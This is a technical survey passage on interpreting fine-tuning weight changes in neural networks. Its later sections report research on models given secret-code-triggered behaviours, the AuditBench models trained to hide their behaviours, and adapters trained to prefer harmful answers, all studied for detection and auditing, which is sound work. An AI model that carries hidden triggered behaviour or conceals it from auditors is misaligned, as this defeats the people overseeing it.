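The same comparison on real data covered the convolutional network VGG-11, fully connected networks trained on six image datasets, and a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. These networks started from fairly large weights. The centered correlation was consistently higher than the uncentered one, especially early in training and in deeper layers. In most cases the two converged later, as the weight changes grew to dominate the initialization.

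However, a high centered correlation doesn't prove that a feature is useful. If ΔW is a single outer product with input pattern v, both centered matrices are multiples of v·vᵀ, so their correlation is exactly 1 for almost any K. Changes early in training often have a low stable rank, which raises the correlation regardless of what the network has learned.

Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation approaches 1 at the start of training for a wide network with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The proof works because one direction dominates, the sum of the training inputs weighted by their labels. This direction contains information about the task, but a lazy network's weight change can contain it too. They also construct datasets that make the early correlation low, so the alignment depends on the data as well as on gradient descent.

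Experiments with a modified optimizer are better evidence that larger changes can bring out features. The optimizer fixes the size of each layer's steps and makes them much larger in the first layer than in the others. On the task with five relevant inputs, both correlations came close to 1 at every initial scale, and WᵀW and G both moved closer to the correct matrix.

### When training amplifies the initial weights

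The cross terms show why a weight change can't be fully understood apart from its reference weights. The squared length of a layer's response to an input x is

```
|Wx|² = |ΔWx|² + 2·(W0x)·(ΔWx) + |W0x|²
```

Suppose the initial response has length 1 and the change contributes a vector of length 2. The squared length of their sum is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 if the two vectors are at right angles and 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 if they point the same way. The centered matrix gives 4 in both cases, so it can't show whether the change added a new response or strengthened an old one.

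Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, found a case in which training mostly strengthened old responses. A simple version of this is to double the first column of the small matrix from the first section:

```
        W0                       W                   W − W0             W / W0
 0.50  -0.80   0.30      1.00  -0.80   0.30      0.50  0.00  0.00      2  1  1
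-0.20   0.60   0.90     -0.40   0.60   0.90     -0.20  0.00  0.00      2  1  1
-0.70  -0.10   0.40     -1.40  -0.10   0.40     -0.70  0.00  0.00      2  1  1
```

The difference shows which input changed, but the numbers in that input's column are the original noise. The ratio shows that the layer now gives the first input twice as much weight. Dividing entry by entry works here only because the amplified direction is a single input. For a direction e that combines several inputs, the right ratio is the length of W·e divided by the length of W0·e.

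Guth and colleagues measured this ratio in a scattering network, an image classifier with fixed spatial filters that learns only how to combine their channels. It had seven hidden layers and classified 92 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They took the main directions e of WᵀW at the end of training and compared W·e with W0·e throughout the run.

The vectors grew much more than they turned. Their cosine similarity to their starting values stayed of order one, while two unrelated vectors with 512 entries, the size in the layer shown, would typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The amplification started with the strongest directions and then spread to weaker ones. To a good approximation, the trained matrix was

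```
W = W0 · A
```

where A stretches the layer's inputs along the learned directions. In this case, the output pattern of each direction in ΔW is mostly the initial weights' random response to that direction. Only the input patterns and their amplification factors contain learned information.

Whitening reverses the stretching by rescaling every direction of W to the same size. Guth and colleagues conclude that this nearly recovers the initialization. They also examined the whitened weights of 50 trained networks for randomness. The share of eigenvalues outside the range expected for a random matrix was 2 percent in the second layer, 4 percent in the fourth and 8 percent in the sixth. Before whitening, the sixth layer's share was more than 25 percent.

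The random-matrix test is weak evidence on its own, because many kinds of matrices have similar spectra. The model of random weights with learned amplification fits less well in narrower networks. Guth and colleagues also found it inadequate, at the widths used in practice, for scattering networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. The model also relies on the spatial filters being fixed, since the filters that ordinary convolutional networks learn don't look like stretched random weights. The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found after LoRA training are closer to the opposite of amplification, since they resemble none of the directions present before that training.

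### Training a model to describe its change

A researcher can train a language model to describe what fine-tuning did to it, instead of interpreting each direction by hand. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) created 4,760 rank-1 LoRA changes. Each made a model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only if the user's message began with a secret code. They then trained one more LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these models so that each would name its topic when asked, and tested the adapter on the other 100.

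In a second task, each change came from 100 invented news stories based on the same headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| What the model had to report | Adapter trained on topics | Adapter trained on headlines | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic | 4.76 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| News headline | 1.25 | 4.22 | 1.00 |

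Each adapter worked well on its own task and was nearly useless on the other. The topic adapter did generalize in other ways, still scoring 4.66 when an invisible character replaced the secret code and describing LoRA changes of higher rank. But an adapter trained to report the code itself failed on all 100 test cases in each of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger is harder than producing the behavior it activates, just as it is hard to guess a password from a program that only checks it.

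The adapter runs inside the modified model and never receives the numbers in ΔW, so it may be interpreting the activations that the change produces rather than the weights. Goel and colleagues leave this question open.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a wider range of behaviors. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained not to admit their hidden behaviors. An AI investigator identified 59 percent of the behaviors when given the adapter and 53 percent when given the next-best tool.

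Models that had none of the behaviors used to train the adapter often falsely reported having one of them. In a smaller model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69 percent of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Shenoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's activations already contain the information and that the adapter mainly helps the model put it into words.

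In both studies, researchers deliberately trained in the behaviors that the models had to report. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for unplanned side effects in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. The models had to report whether fine-tuning had made them more or less willing to comply with various kinds of harmful requests.

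On new models and new kinds of requests, a standard adapter averaged 35.3 points out of 100 across several accuracy measures. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations scored 36.8, and always giving the most common answer scored 33.7. A new design, which processes the original weights' output separately from the change's contribution, scored 41.3.

On the hardest version of the task for Qwen3-14B, the new design scored 32.5 when given both the original weights' output and the change's contribution, 18.4 with only the original weights' output, and 17.4 with only the change's contribution. Scores varied by several points between training runs, but the result fits the role of the cross terms, since a change's effect depends on the weights it modifies.

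### Classifying changes by their spectra

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tries to identify a model's training objective from its weight change, without running the model. The experiment used 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten had ordinary training on good answers. Others had preference training with the labels reversed, so the model learned to prefer either harmful or unhelpful answers. A third group was made without training, by inserting directions computed from the model's activations directly into the adapter.

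For each layer, Paul recorded the size and spectrum of the change and how closely its singular directions matched those of the ordinary adapters. A simple classifier then separated every pair of groups perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The match between singular directions had the most influence on the classifier, and the size of the change had the least.

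The test sets had only two to five adapters per group. The ordinary adapters were also trained with a different method from the reversed-preference ones, so the classifier could have separated them by method. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful preferences avoids this problem. But all the preference-trained adapters used the same random seed. Those with the same objective differed mainly in the number of training steps, so the classifier may have recognized a small set of training examples rather than a general objective.

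A classifier trained to tell reversed-preference adapters from ordinary ones performed far worse on changes made by another method. It scored every inserted-direction adapter below every reversed-preference one, for an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that such a detector would need separate calibration for each training method.

The classifier's score was also only coarsely related to behavior. Models trained on harmful preferences complied with 26.6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 11.2 percent for ordinary models. Across 24 adapters, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the compliance rate. But most scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between the two groups. Models trained on unhelpful preferences also scored near 1, although they complied with only 15.3 percent of the harmful requests.

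### Tests that separate a feature from a pattern

Descriptions and classifiers can show that a change contains information about training, but not that the network uses a particular direction. A direct test changes the direction's strength and measures what happens:

```
W(s) = W + (s − 1) · σ·u·vᵀ
```

Setting s to 0 removes the direction, 1 leaves the network unchanged, and 2 doubles the direction. Running the same test on a random direction of equal strength provides a control. This control matters because in Altaf's random-change experiment, an arbitrary change with a realistic spectrum was enough to ruin a model's arithmetic. Behavior on unrelated tasks is another useful control, because a direction that affects everything is unlikely to represent a specific feature.

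In a removal test on scattering networks of width 128, Guth and colleagues kept only the 30 or so strongest directions of a layer's weights. Accuracy did not fall, so the noise in the other directions was unnecessary for accuracy. In a deeper network, they also tried the directions along which the layer's inputs varied most, chosen without labels. In the early layers, these worked almost as well as the strongest directions of the trained weights. A direction can therefore pass a removal test because it carries a lot of the signal, even if it isn't specific to the task.

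Gradually scaling a direction gives more information than removing it. According to *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026), *Spectral Surgery* (Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the strengths of a trained adapter's singular directions without changing the directions themselves. If a behavior gets steadily stronger as a direction's scale s increases, while other abilities stay the same, the direction probably contributes to that behavior. Comparing models trained for different lengths of time gives weaker evidence. Paul found that larger weight changes went with more harmful compliance among models trained on harmful preferences, but longer training altered the directions as well as their size.

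A transplant tests whether a direction is enough by itself to produce a behavior. The researcher adds σ·u·vᵀ to the reference weights and checks whether the behavior appears. This check can give a false positive. When Paul inserted directions, the models produced only repetitive nonsense, but an automated safety classifier labeled 99.4 percent of it unsafe. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, rated none of 300 responses harmful.

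Yoshida and colleagues transplanted activations instead of weights. They paired models that fine-tuning had made safer with models it had made riskier, then copied some of one model's activations into the other as it described its own change. Copying the output of the original weights in late layers had the largest effect on whether the model called itself safer or riskier. Copying only the contribution of the fine-tuning change had a smaller effect with the standard adapter, and sometimes shifted the answer in the wrong direction. These tests show what the self-report depended on, but they don't show what caused the difference in safety.

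If training mainly amplifies the initial weights, the way to transfer learned features to a network with a different initialization is to apply the same amplification to its weights rather than add ΔW, whose output patterns are specific to the old random weights. Guth and colleagues did this by generating new random weights and stretching them along the directions learned by a trained scattering network. The new network reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, or 89 percent after they retrained its final layer, compared with 92 percent for the original. Most comparable methods without learned features scored below 83 percent, though one reached 90 percent.

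Repeating the training with another seed shows whether a direction arose by chance. A researcher can compare directions directly if the runs start from the same checkpoint, but networks trained from different random starts must first be aligned with a rotation that matches their activations on the same inputs. After this alignment, Guth and colleagues found that small scattering networks shared their strongest weight directions, and that wider networks agreed more closely. In ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the activations of most layers also matched better as width increased. But in the last few layers, the remaining mismatch was about as large as the activations, even in the widest networks tested.
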